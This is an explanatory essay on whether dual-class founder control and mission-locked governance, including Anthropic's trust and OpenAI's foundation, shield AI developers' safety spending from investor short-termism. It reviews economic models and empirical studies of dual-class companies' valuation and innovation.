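# Founder control and mission-locked governance as protection from investor short-termism

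## What investor pressure is and which parts of it voting control can block

Founder control and mission-locked governance allow a company to take money from outside investors without letting them decide who runs it. In a founder-controlled company, the founders hold shares with extra votes. A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to keep a company to a stated purpose whoever owns its shares. Often a trust or a charity chooses the directors. Founders control Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the board. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 and combines founder votes with a trust.

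Supporters argue that extra votes shield founders from short-term market demands and let them focus on long-term goals. Opponents answer that the votes entrench the people in charge, protecting them from removal even when the company would do better without them. FCLTGlobal, a nonprofit that promotes long-term investing, acknowledges in its report *Power Play* that both sides have strong arguments.

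### Shares, votes and directors

An ordinary share gives its holder a vote at shareholder meetings and a claim on part of the company's profits and value, known as cash-flow rights. If every share carries one vote, someone with 10% of the shares has 10% of the cash-flow rights and 10% of the votes.

Shareholders elect a board of directors, which sets the company's strategy and hires and fires the chief executive. Anthropic, like many large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains that shareholders there must consent to some major transactions, but the board makes the ordinary business decisions. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act in someone else's interest. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to use their position for their own benefit, and the duty of care requires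 them to inform themselves before they decide.

Delaware courts give directors wide discretion within these duties. Under the business judgment rule, a court will not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and in good faith, even if it turns out to have been unwise, so long as most of them had no conflicting interest in it. A board that delays a product for more testing, and believes the delay serves the company, therefore has little to fear from a shareholder lawsuit. If investors can still push the board into launching too early, they must have some power over it other than the ability to sue.

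### The claim, and the channels through which investors press

Short-termism means giving up investment worth more in the long run to raise near-term profit or share price. The claim tested here is that AI developers underinvest in long-run safety because investors press for near-term returns, and that control by founders or by a mission-bound body removes the pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes a company that has promised customers a launch and reserved the computing capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects the quarter's results to fall short. Someone must have the authority to order a delay and keep it from being overruled.

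Some safety spending protects the company. A model that leaks customers' data will lose its maker sales and bring lawsuits, so a patient investor would gladly pay to prevent leaks. Skimping on such work is short-termism in the strict sense. But some of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought the product or owned a share. An investor who cared only about money would pay too little to prevent that harm, even with a fifty-year horizon. Spending enough on it takes decision-makers who also care about something besides the company's value.

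Investors can pressure a company through votes and board seats, takeovers and activist campaigns, the share price, and the terms they set for new funding. Voting control works better against some of these than others.

Voting is the simplest form of investor pressure. Shareholders who dislike a costly delay can replace the directors who allowed it, or threaten to. Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor and long-standing critic of shares with extra votes, told the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance that 51% of the shares in a one-vote company guarantees control, and that around 30% is enough for effective control. A founder with a majority of the votes cannot lose a contested election, so shareholders cannot use this form of pressure against that founder.

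Takeovers and activist campaigns depend on votes too. A hostile bidder buys enough shares to outvote the incumbents. An activist fund buys a small stake and asks the other shareholders to back its candidates for the board. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026), a survey of the research, cites the argument that activist funds have replaced hostile bids as the main threat to incumbents, because institutional investors pressed established companies to dismantle their older takeover defences. A controller's extra votes stop both. They are written into the company's charter from the day it lists, and nobody can remove them without the controller's consent. Activists still campaign at controlled companies, but they have to rely on persuasion, publicity and litigation.

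The share price also affects managers through their pay. Technology companies pay executives and staff partly in stock, so a fall in the price makes them poorer and makes it harder to hire engineers. Voting control weakens this pressure, since a low price no longer invites a takeover bid or a shareholder revolt, but it doesn't prevent the loss of wealth. How much of that loss the founder bears depends on cash-flow rights, which are central to the case against extra votes in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019). Managers of a company with scattered shareholders fear replacement, and a majority owner bears most of the cost of a bad decision, but a controller with a small stake faces neither check. If a founder with 10% of the shares makes a decision that cuts the company's value by $1 billion, the founder loses $100 million and the other shareholders lose $900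 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel are concerned with self-dealing and empire-building, but the same arithmetic applies if such a founder wants to spend heavily on safety, since other shareholders would bear most of the cost.

Voting control cannot stop new investors from offering a lower price, asking for conditions or walking away. When the office-rental company WeWork tried to list in 2019, it first planned shares with 20 votes each for its founder, Adam Neumann, then cut the number to 10, then withdrew the offering, as Renaissance Capital recounts. In an interview with Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried makes a similar point about OpenAI, saying that after the initial choice of a nonprofit, the need for funds constrained every later change of structure. A company that funds itself from profits can largely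 ignore this pressure, but frontier AI developers cannot yet do that. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its public offering and another $26 billion in a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

### The arithmetic of extra votes

Companies usually create founder control with dual-class shares, which are two or more classes of stock with different numbers of votes per share. The most common ratio is ten votes to one. In a company with 100 shares, for example, the founder might own 10 shares with ten votes each and the public 90 with one vote each. The founder would then have 100 of the 190 votes, or 52.6%, with 10% of the equity. The gap between the two percentages, here 42.6 points, is called the wedge. SpaceX listed in June 2026 with ten-vote shares for insiders, and Adams and Ferreira put Elon Musk's cash-flow rights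 there at about 42% and his votes at more than 80%.

If the founder owns a fraction *e* of the shares, each with *k* votes, and everyone else's shares carry one vote each, the founder holds *ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*) of the votes. The founder has a majority whenever *e* is greater than 1 / (*k* + 1).

| Votes per founder share | Stake above which the founder outvotes everyone else | Example |
|---|---|---|
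| 1 | 50% | Ordinary company |
| 2 | 33.3% | |
| 5 | 16.7% | |
| 10 | 9.1% | SpaceX |
| 20 | 4.8% | Lyft, Pinterest |
| 70 | 1.4% | Zynga's founder, against the one-vote public shares |

(Bebchuk and Kastiel, who supply the Lyft, Pinterest and Zynga ratios, print 18.2% for the five-vote case. The formula gives 16.7%.)

Some companies secure control without a set ratio of insider to public votes per share. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, sold the public shares with no votes, and Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that its two founders could keep control with as little as 2.8% of the equity between them. Other charters give a particular group a fixed entitlement to votes or board seats. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford Motor Company however few shares it owns, and in early 2015 it owned 1.78%. The controlling family of the New York Times Company elects 70% of the directors with less than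 11% of the equity. Anthropic's charter includes both kinds of entitlement, with votes for its founders and board seats for its trust.

These wide gaps between ownership and control are typical of dual-class companies. Bebchuk and Kastiel collected the charters of a set of these companies by hand and found that 43% used a ten-to-one voting ratio, 8% a higher ratio, 19% non-voting stock and 25% a fixed entitlement. The remaining 5% had milder arrangements. More than 80% of the controllers could have cut their stake below 10% without losing control.

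Adams and Ferreira find that about 10% of American companies going public in 2000 had unequal voting rights, compared with about 35% in 2025. Wider samples give higher figures. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts 37 dual-class listings among 90 in 2025, or 41.1%. Adams and Ferreira start from Ritter's database but exclude some companies, such as those listed through an "Up-C", a structure in which the earlier owners keep their stake in a partnership beneath the listed company and usually hold a separate class of voting stock in the listed company. Across all offerings, including blank-check shells that raise money to buy a private business, 41.6% of listings from 2013 to 2025 were dual-class, compared with 25.9% among the operating companies that Adams and Ferreira prefer to study.

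The figure for 2025 alone is limited evidence, because few companies list in a typical recent year and the dual-class share was only 22.2% in 2024 by Ritter's count. But the share has drifted upward since about 2010 in every version of the sample, most steeply among the companies closest to AI. In Ritter's list, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in 2025 were dual-class. Dual-class companies also tend to be larger. Adams and Ferreira find that they made up close to 95% of that year's technology listings when weighted by market value.

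### Who decides, what they may weigh, and who chooses them

Extra votes for founders settle who decides. They do not oblige the founder to pursue any particular goal. SpaceX relies on this device.

A company's legal purpose affects what its directors may weigh. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may treat workers, customers or the public well, but they are supposed to seek the lawful and ethical course that is best for shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected and a stated public benefit. Anthropic is a PBC, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to list its shares, gives its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. PBC status does not by itself close any of the channels of investor pressure, because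 shareholders still elect the board and can replace directors if they dislike how those directors balance these interests. But it gives a director who wants to put safety above revenue a stronger legal basis for doing so.

A company can have a trust or charity, rather than its shareholders, choose most or all of its directors. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI's operating company, which is also a PBC. As long as the trust or charity keeps this power, outside shareholders cannot vote in a new board majority, just as they cannot when a founder holds most of the votes. Trustees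 who own no shares also have no personal wealth tied to the share price, while the executives they oversee generally do.

All of these devices remove a penalty for the people in charge, but none gives them a motive to use that freedom in a particular way. Under the same share structure, a founder who no longer fears dismissal over a weak quarter can pursue safety research, a faster race to the next model, or personal interests. Adams and Ferreira write of visionary executives that "any arrangement that protects the right ones will protect the wrong ones as well". The Council of Institutional Investors, which has campaigned against dual-class shares for years, goes further in The Star's *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026), warning that the approach can entrench management over time and keep it from seeing the need to change strategy.

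If trustees choose the directors, this uncertainty shifts to the trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that Anthropic's arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Even trustees of excellent character may have the right to decide and still not get the result they want. Ben & Jerry's had independent directors who could override its owner, Unilever, to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 they announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's licence. In 2022 Unilever overrode them and gave that licensee the right to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel permanently. Fried, who told Gioino this story as a warning to AI companies, concludes that the directors brought about the opposite of what they intended.

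Sharma proposes judging any AI company that promises restraint by whether it has the authority to pause a launch, enough money to sustain the delay, and consequences for managers who bypass the rules. Voting control can secure the authority. The money depends on revenue and the next round of investors, and the consequences depend on whether the people with authority are willing to use it against their own executives or themselves.

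## The economic argument for and against giving founders permanent control

The case for founder control starts with outside investors' limited information about the company. A research programme that will pay off in eight years looks much like waste in this year's accounts. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988) examines how this affects managers when anyone can bid for the company. A year of low profit can therefore push the share price below what the company is worth, allowing a raider to buy it cheaply. Managers who fear this protect current profit by cutting long-term investment. How far they do so depends on what shareholders believe, how much inside information raiders have, and how badly the managers want to stay in control.

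Many economists objected that managers would gain nothing by cutting investment to lift profit, because investors would expect the cut and discount the profit. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may cut anyway. Investors see profit but not the investment behind it, so they subtract the amount they expect managers to have inflated it by. If a manager doesn't inflate profit, investors still apply the discount, and the company looks worse than it is. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if no manager inflated profit, but no manager gains by stopping alone.

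The model gives a formula for the damage. Let *r* be the return that investors require, π the chance in each period that a takeover forces managers to sell their shares at the market price, and *a* the weight that investors put on current profit when they forecast later profit. Managers then reject any hidden investment that returns less than

(1 + *r*) / (1 − π) × (1 + π*a* / *r*) − 1.

With no takeover threat, the return managers require equals *r*. If, for illustration, *r* is 10%, π is 5% and *a* is 0.2, they require 27%. They therefore turn down investments returning between 10% and 27%, even though these are worth making.

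This applies only to spending that outsiders cannot identify as investment. A new factory is easy to see, and accountants report research and development separately. Stein's examples of hidden investment are better service for clients and low prices meant to win market share. Extra weeks of safety testing before a release would often be hidden too, since they appear in the accounts as higher costs and later revenue. Young companies should feel less of this pressure, because their current profit is a poor predictor of their future. Stein reports a joke among analysts of high-tech start-ups: "We don't worry about current earnings—until they turn positive." If so, the pressure on AI developers should grow as they mature.

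Michael Jensen, the financial economist whom Stein was answering, thought market pressure was mostly healthy. He argued that it stops managers from spending shareholders' money on projects that only the managers want, and that managers' complaints about it are self-serving. As evidence that investors don't dislike long-term spending, he pointed out that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment. Stein replied that managers who demand a 27% return announce only excellent projects, so investors would welcome the announcements even if companies were passing up other good projects.

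A research cut made under market pressure is weak evidence, on its own, that managers have damaged the company. *The Signaling Role of Seemingly Myopic Investment Behavior* studies a 2003 mutual fund trading scandal that put pressure on the share prices of companies that the funds involved owned. The more exposed companies were more likely to cut research and development to meet or narrowly beat analysts' forecasts. But these cuts were associated with better long-run performance, which suggests that some companies cut research to signal strength.

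### Able founders and poor ones

Protection from takeovers helps shareholders only if the founder uses it well. Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) built a model around this condition in *Dual class IPOs*. In the model, a founder takes a company public and chooses between two projects, one of which is worth more in the end but shows fewer early signs of success. Before the outcome is known, outside shareholders receive a rough signal of progress, and a rival may try to take over. If each share carries one vote, the founder can lose control after a bad signal, which makes the quicker, less valuable project attractive. A founder with enough extra votes can choose the slower project and wait.

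Investors cannot tell good founders from bad ones. In the longer working-paper version, *Dual Class IPOs, Share Recapitalizations, and Unifications* (2006), a talented founder works hard without finding it a burden and gets more out of the long-term project. An untalented founder finds effort a burden, does no better with the long-term project than with the short-term one, and stops trying once their control is secure.

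Suppose, using invented numbers, that a founder with secure control picks the long-term project, which makes the company worth 100 if the founder is talented and 50 if not. A founder who fears removal picks the short-term project, which makes it worth 80 if the founder is talented and 70 if not. Leaving aside what a rival might add, secure control raises the company's expected value only if the chance that the founder is talented exceeds 50%. If the long-term project made the company worth 130 under a talented founder, a 29% chance would be enough. Chemmanur and Jiao accordingly expect dual-class shares to serve investors best where founders have strong reputations and long-term projects are worth much more than short-term ones. AI developers plausibly have such projects, but investors have to judge the founders' reputations for themselves.

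Investors cannot judge a founder's ability from the share structure. Founders of any ability have a reason to want extra votes, because control brings private benefits that other shareholders do not share, such as pay, perks, status or pet projects. An untalented founder also chooses the same structure a talented one would, because any other choice would reveal the lack of talent.

In the working paper, a founder whose first project failed gives up the extra votes when the company needs to sell more shares for its next project, because investors would otherwise pay too little for the new shares. Even an untalented founder does this. But this correction for bad founders depends on the company's need for new money, so it would disappear at a company that could pay for its projects out of profit.

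### Why fear of dismissal lowers effort

Another argument for founder control is that it encourages founders to work harder. Founders cannot take back the work they put into a company, and if someone else controls it, that person can dismiss them and keep the result. Economists call this a holdup problem. Elon Musk described it in 2025 when he demanded more control at Tesla, which has a single class of shares. He said he did not "feel comfortable building a robot army here and then being ousted" (quoted in Adams and Ferreira).

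*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) models how founder control affects a company as it ages. At the start, the founder puts in effort *x* at a personal cost of ½κ*x*², where κ sets how quickly the cost rises with effort. This effort produces a cash flow of *x*·*e*^(*gt*) in year *t*, which grows at rate *g*. Outsiders cannot observe the effort, so no contract can reward it directly.

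Each year, before paying dividends, the founder diverts a share of the cash flow, *b*(*t*) = φ(1 − *e*^(−τ*t*)). The share starts at zero and rises towards a ceiling of φ, at a speed set by τ. Kim and colleagues assume that it rises because founders become more entrenched, and take more, the longer they hold office. A diverted dollar is worth γ to the founder, which is less than a dollar, so diversion wastes money. The founder starts with a stake of α in the company and keeps a fraction Λ of it after selling shares to the public, leaving a stake of αΛ.

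In the model, shareholders in a single-class company can dismiss the founder at any time and appoint a replacement who diverts no company money but also adds no value. Once the founder has done the work, shareholders gain by dismissing the founder immediately, and they cannot credibly promise beforehand that they won't. A founder who expects this works only for the dividends on the remaining stake. In a dual-class company, shareholders cannot dismiss the founder, who therefore works for both the dividends and the money available to divert later.

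Let *D* be the present value of all the cash flow that one unit of effort produces, and *B* the present value of the part that a permanently secure founder will divert. With a discount rate of *r*,

*D* = 1 / (*r* − *g*) and *B* = φ[1 / (*r* − *g*) − 1 / (*r* − *g* + τ)].

The founder's effort is then

- αΛ*D* / κ in a single-class company
- [αΛ*D* + (γ − αΛ)*B*] / κ in a dual-class company.

The term γ − αΛ is the founder's gain from diverting a dollar, minus the dividend the founder would have received on it.

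This example uses illustrative values, not estimates from data: *r* − *g* = 0.05, αΛ = 0.2, γ = 0.7, φ = 0.55 and τ = 0.2. *D* is then 20 and *B* is 0.55 × (20 − 4) = 8.8. If we leave out κ, which divides everything equally, single-class effort is 0.2 × 20 = 4 and dual-class effort is 4 + 0.5 × 8.8 = 8.4, or 2.1 times as much. The share price is effort multiplied by the value that reaches shareholders. The single-class price is therefore 4 × 20 = 80 and the dual-class price starts 17.6% higher, at 8.4 × (20 − 8.8) = 94.1.

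| Year | Share of cash flow the founder diverts | Dual-class dividends compared with single-class | Dual-class share price compared with single-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +110% | +17.6% |
| 5 | 35% | +37% | +3.0% |
| 7 | 41% | +23% | about equal |
| 10 | 48% | +10% | −2.4% |
| 20 | 54% | −3.4% | −5.1% |
| Long run | 55% | −5.5% | −5.5% |

The prices become equal after about 7.2 years, although the dual-class company pays higher dividends until after year 15. Its price advantage ends before its dividend advantage because buyers account for future diversion.

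With the other values unchanged, this reversal occurs only if φ, the ceiling on diversion, is between 0.50 and 0.75. Below that range, diversion never cancels out the gain from the founder's extra effort, and above it, the dual-class shares are cheaper from the first day. At φ = 0.9, for example, the founder works 2.8 times as hard, but the shares still start 22% cheaper. Even so, Kim and colleagues show that founders always choose the extra votes if γ is at least as large as α, which in this example is true of any founder who began with 70% of the company or less.

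A sunset clause in a company's charter ends extra voting rights after a set time or event. Kim and colleagues warn that sunsets weaken founders' incentive to work, because founders expect less diversion later. In the model's example, a ten-year sunset cuts the founder's effort from 2.1 to 1.29 times the single-class level, and the initial share price is 14% higher than the single-class company's instead of 17.6% higher. But from year ten, the shares are worth 29% more than the single-class company's, because the diversion stops and the results of the founder's early work remain. Investors who plan to hold for decades would probably prefer the sunset.

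That comparison is biased toward the sunset because the founder in the model works only at the beginning, and the company loses nothing when the founder leaves. Real founders may keep contributing for years. The model also assumes that the founder's effort makes the company more valuable whoever runs it later. *Management Entrenchment* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) describes managers who invest in things that pay off only under their own management, which makes them expensive to replace. Such work would look like dedication but leave shareholders worse off.

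There is some support for the idea that controllers need a reward beyond their shares. In *Contracting About Private Benefits of Control*, Gilson and Schwartz (around 2013) argue that some private benefits are an efficient reward for a controller's effort, provided the controller can credibly promise to take no more than that. Without such a promise, some worthwhile companies never get funded, because investors expect the controller to take too much. Extra votes do not provide that promise. In the Kim, Levit and Michaely model, the founder's security lasts forever and the only limit on diversion is φ, a parameter set outside the model. In their data on American companies, valuations rise after a switch to dual-class shares and then fade. This fits the model's predictions about timing but does not show what φ is at any particular company.

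### How extra votes could make a founder easier to replace

*Unbundling Ownership and Control* (Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner, 2013) concludes that in some companies, separating votes from cash-flow rights can make it easier to hand control to someone who would run the company better. In the arguments above, by contrast, extra votes protect founders from removal.

Suppose an insider runs a company and owns 60% of it, and an outsider owns the other 40%. Profit would be 100 under the insider and 120 under the outsider, but each knows only their own ability. If control can move without shares changing hands, the two can tell each other how able they are and let the better manager take over. The insider's part of the profit then rises from 60 to 72. Neither has a reason to exaggerate, because a weaker manager who takes over reduces the profit on their own shares.

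If votes come attached to shares, an outsider who wants control has to buy a controlling block. The insider knows more about what the company is worth under its present management and can use this to hold out for a higher price, so some handovers that would have benefited both of them fail. Ferreira and colleagues find that transferring control without shares always solves this problem as long as both people own enough of the company to run it responsibly. If the minimum is 20%, this works for an insider who owns between 20% and 80%. Outside that range, some shares may also have to change hands, and the best arrangement pays a departing insider partly in shares, so that the insider still gains from the successor's better management.

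The result depends on the insider caring only about profit. In the example, an insider who valued being in charge at more than 12 would refuse to leave without compensation. With a 10% stake, the insider would gain only 2 from the handover, so a much weaker attachment to the job would block it. Ferreira and colleagues find that handovers become easier as the insider's stake falls, but they assume that founders get no private benefits from control. If founders do get such benefits, a smaller stake can make handovers harder. A founder who believed, even sincerely, that nobody else could be trusted with powerful AI would be especially reluctant to leave.

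*Separating Ownership and Information* (2022), summarised on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that ownership and control must be separated for control to be traded efficiently when insiders and outsiders both have private information. Its model covers closely held companies with two large owners, not listed ones with thousands of shareholders. Adams and Ferreira describe related work by At, Burkart and Lee on takeovers of companies with scattered shareholders. In that work, non-voting shares let a good bidder gain control more cheaply, but they can do the same for a bidder who would damage the company, so some separation is best and too much is harmful. Adams and Ferreira find no sign that chief executives of dual-class companies stay longer, and they treat it as an open empirical question whether separation does more to entrench managers or to make them easier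 to replace. Either way, a founder with a majority of the votes cannot be removed without their consent.

### Patience and concern for outsiders

All of these models measure founder control by its effects on the founder and the shareholders. Some safety work is worthwhile by that measure. Suppose a programme costs $100 million and saves the company $120 million a year later, a return of 20%. A patient owner who requires 10% would pay for it, but the manager in the earlier example, who requires 27% because of the takeover threat, would not. Extra votes could correct this by protecting the manager from a takeover.

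Now suppose that the programme costs $100 million, saves the company $60 million, and prevents $200 million in expected harm to other people, all in present value. It is clearly worth doing, but the company would lose $40 million because the $200 million benefit goes to others. Even a patient owner interested only in money would therefore turn it down.

A founder who cares about those outsiders might approve it, and extra votes let a founder with a 20% stake do so while bearing only $8 million of the $40 million loss. That founder would go ahead if they valued a dollar of harm avoided for strangers at more than four cents of their own money. A sole owner would bear the whole loss and would need to value it at more than twenty cents. But the same founder would also lose only $8 million on a vanity project that cost the company $40 million.

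Kim and colleagues' definition of diversion covers both cases because it includes any project that loses money for shareholders and benefits the founder. The safety programme would count if the founder valued it. Their model therefore predicts that founders with secure control become freer over time to spend on unprofitable safety work. The model counts such spending as waste because it leaves out the people who benefit. Including them could change that conclusion for a particular programme.

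A separate difficulty is that founders in the economic model put their extra effort into whatever increases cash flow. At an AI developer, that could include making its systems reliable enough for cautious customers, but it would also include making them more capable and selling them more widely. If greater capability brings greater danger to outsiders, the founder's extra effort may add to the harm, and the share price would still rise.

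Trustees who own no shares are the extreme case. They lose no money on the safety programme, so even slight concern for outsiders would be enough for them to approve it. They also lose no money if the programme is badly run, so in these models they would have no financial reason to check whether it is.

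## Whether dual-class companies invest and innovate more

Dual-class companies spend less on research than single-class companies on average, although they would be expected to spend more if extra votes free founders to invest for the long run. Kim and colleagues studied American listed companies from 1971 to 2022. Research and development spending came to 2.4% of assets a year at the dual-class companies and 4.2% at the single-class ones. Capital spending, such as on buildings and equipment, was also lower at the dual-class companies, at 7.2% of assets compared with 8.3%. The two groups' patents received about the same number of citations.

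These averages are a poor guide to the effect of extra votes because the dual-class companies were larger, older and deeper in debt, and a family-owned newspaper would spend little on research under any share structure. Companies that changed their share structure provide a better test.

### Valuation after a switch

Kim and colleagues identified about 1,150 companies that had dual-class shares at some point. About 230 of them were already listed with one class of shares and created a second with different voting rights, which is called a recapitalization. About 350 merged their classes into one, which is called a unification. The main analysis covers the 186 recapitalizations and 224 unifications with enough data before and after the change. It excludes financial companies, utilities and very small companies.

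The method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in companies that switched with the change over the same years in companies that did not:

effect of the switch = (after − before, companies that switched) − (after − before, companies that did not).

Suppose the outcome is Tobin's q, a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. If q rises from 1.8 to 2.1 at a company that switches to two share classes, and from 1.8 to 1.9 at similar companies that keep one, the estimated effect is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that raised q in both groups, such as a rising stock market. Kim and colleagues compare companies in the same industry and year, and follow them from five years before the switch to eleven years after it.

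The comparison is fair only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the switch. Their valuations and patents did move in parallel beforehand, which supports this assumption. But a founder who was already planning a research push might create extra votes to carry it out. The plan would not show up in the earlier figures, and its results would look like an effect of the votes.

Kim and colleagues respond to the broader concern that a particular sort of founder chooses dual-class shares. In their model, this self-selection could produce a temporary rise in valuation only if the founders who choose extra votes become entrenched more slowly than others. Those founders would also put in less effort, so their companies should produce fewer patents, but in the data they produce more. However, the argument assumes that companies differ in only one respect at a time, and it doesn't account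 for a founder who times the switch to suit a new plan.

The table gives the average effects. A dagger marks estimates that are not statistically distinguishable from zero at the 10% level. The citation columns show a transformed count, not the raw number of citations.

| Years after the switch | q after recapitalization | q after unification | Patent citations after recapitalization | Patent citations after unification |
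|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | +0.19 | −0.42† | +0.27 | −0.37† |
| 4–7 | +0.18 | −0.67 | +0.36 | −0.71 |
| 8–11 | +0.06† | −0.44† | +0.67 | −0.78 |

In the year of a recapitalization, q rose by 0.21 relative to companies that kept a single class. The recapitalizing companies had an average q of about 1.8 the year before, so this was a rise of roughly 12%. The gap lasted about five years, then shrank, and had essentially disappeared by year ten. After a unification, q fell and later partly recovered. It did not fall at companies that unified under a sunset clause.

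The fade after year five is statistically clear, but the initial gain is less certain. Kim and colleagues also matched each recapitalizing company with a single-class company in the same industry that was similar in size and in whether it reported research spending. In that comparison, the gain in the first years was 0.14, which they could not distinguish from zero.

A separate test also found a gain. Until 1986 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) required one vote per share, while the American Stock Exchange and Nasdaq allowed companies to recapitalize with unequal voting rights. Takeover threats were growing in the early 1980s, so companies on all three exchanges had reason to want protection, but NYSE companies could not get it by recapitalizing. At 22 companies that recapitalized on the other two exchanges, q rose by about 0.28 relative to matched NYSE companies over the following five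 to eleven quarters. The sample is small, and the period is too short to show whether the gain later faded.

Investors' immediate reactions depended on the company's age. Kim and colleagues measured share returns relative to the market in the week surrounding each of 116 recapitalization announcements. Shares in companies that had been public for 12 years or less gained 2.9%, while those in older companies lost about 0.6%. For the 61 unification announcements, younger companies' shares barely moved and older companies' shares gained about 4.9%.

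These reactions are hard to reconcile with the changes in q. If a switch raises a company's value by 12%, its shares should rise by more than 2.9% on the news, unless investors had largely expected the switch or are slow to recognize its value. The mismatch is larger for unifications. Four to seven years after companies unified, their q was 0.67 lower than the comparison implies it would otherwise have been, a loss of about a quarter of its starting level. Yet investors had reacted to the news with indifference or approval. The two analyses use somewhat different samples, but other things these companies were doing at the time probably account for part of the change in q.

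### Patents after a switch

Kim and colleagues measure the founder's effort by counting the citations that a company's patents receive over the next three years. They transform the count with a function that behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but is also defined at zero, because many companies have no patents. Citations rise after a recapitalization and are still rising when the data end. The rise is at least as large in the matched sample.

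An effect of 0.67 on this scale would nearly double citations at a company that already had many, but most of the effect comes from companies that went from having no cited patents to having some. Eight to eleven years after a recapitalization, a company was 12.7 percentage points more likely to have any cited patents than the comparison implies it would have been without one. Among companies that would have had cited patents anyway, Kim and colleagues estimate the effect at between −0.23 and −0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero.

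That matters for AI developers, which already do a lot of research. Extra votes may help a company start inventing, but there is no sign here that they make an inventive company more productive.

The fall in citations after unifications may be partly due to changes in top management rather than in voting rights. In about 15% of the unifications, a founder or a member of the controlling family left top management within two years before or after the switch. Without those cases, the estimated fall is smaller and no longer statistically significant.

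The evidence for the proposed mechanism, the holdup problem, is mixed. Fear of dismissal should discourage founders most where work is hard to move to another company because the equipment is specialised and workers have few other industries to go to. Valuations fit this prediction, and so do patents after unifications, but patents after recapitalizations do not. The long-run rise in citations is 0.44 in the more specialised industries and 0.68 in the less specialised ones, and the 0.44 figure is not statistically significant.

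### Investment when sales are weak

To look for private benefits, Kim and colleagues examined capital spending in the fifth of cases with the weakest sales growth, when shareholders might want cuts. Economists treat a lower q as a sign of poorer investment opportunities. Single-class companies spent less when their q was lower, and young dual-class companies did much the same. At dual-class companies that had been public for more than 12 years, spending hardly varied with q.

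Kim and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to shrink, drawing on earlier work by Bertrand and Mullainathan, among others, in which entrenched managers prefer to preserve what they have already built. But a founder who kept building through a temporary slump in the share price would produce the same pattern, and supporters of extra votes would call that patience. Kim and colleagues also caution that dual-class shares affect q itself, which could distort the comparison.

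The premium that investors pay for votes is more direct evidence that private benefits grow as a company ages. At 114 companies where both classes of shares trade, the premium averaged 5.1%. It was 9.6 percentage points higher when a company was in the oldest quarter of the sample than when it was in the youngest. Buyers have little reason to pay more for votes unless control brings them something beyond the shares' ordinary financial returns. However, differences in trading and the chance of a takeover contest also affect the premium.

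### The 2019 version found the opposite on patents

The 2026 paper replaces *Sticking around Too Long?* (Kim and Michaely, 2019), which found that innovation deteriorates as dual-class companies age. The 2019 version used data on 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015, and compared companies that had been public for at least 12 years with younger ones. As companies aged, the number of patents fell 27% more at dual-class companies than at similar single-class companies, and citations fell 23% more. Profit margins and sales per employee also deteriorated more. Kim and Michaely concluded that protection from the stock market becomes less useful as a company matures.

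The patent data changed between the two versions. The 2019 paper used a dataset whose compilers had dropped any patent that matched more than one listed stock. A company with two traded classes has two listed stocks, so the dataset was disproportionately missing dual-class companies' patents. For the new version, Kim and colleagues filled the gaps with Patent Office records, but only for companies that had been dual-class at some point. This could have inflated those companies' patents relative to other companies', but using the additional records for all companies gave a similar rise after recapitalizations.

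The new analysis also includes companies that never filed a patent, which the 2019 patent analysis left out. It follows each company through a change of structure, whereas the 2019 analysis compared older companies with younger ones. Kim and Michaely acknowledged that such comparisons are weak because many of the older dual-class companies were probably family businesses, while many of the younger ones were technology companies run by entrepreneurs.

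Studying switches cannot fully explain the reversal, however, because the 2026 paper also follows companies from their stock market listing, with no switch involved, and citations still grow faster with age at dual-class companies. The reversal may also come from the patent records, the choice of companies, or the comparison of each company with its own past. Kim and colleagues do not work out how much each contributed.

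The result on unifications also reversed. In the 2019 paper, companies that unified kept more of their valuation after their fifth year than companies that stayed dual-class, but in the 2026 paper they lost value by comparison. In both versions, investors react better to recapitalizations at young companies and to unifications at older ones, and older dual-class companies adjust their investment less when sales are weak. The findings that appear in both versions deserve more confidence than any of the results on patents.

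### Other studies of dual-class innovation

*Dual‐class share structure and innovation* (Baran, Forst and Via, 2023) compared dual-class companies with single-class companies that had similar protection against takeovers. Companies where insiders' control exceeded their ownership by a wider margin produced more and better patents and got more out of their research spending. These gains came mainly from companies that were short of finance or in highly competitive industries, and they depended on the company having innovative insiders. They faded within ten years of listing.

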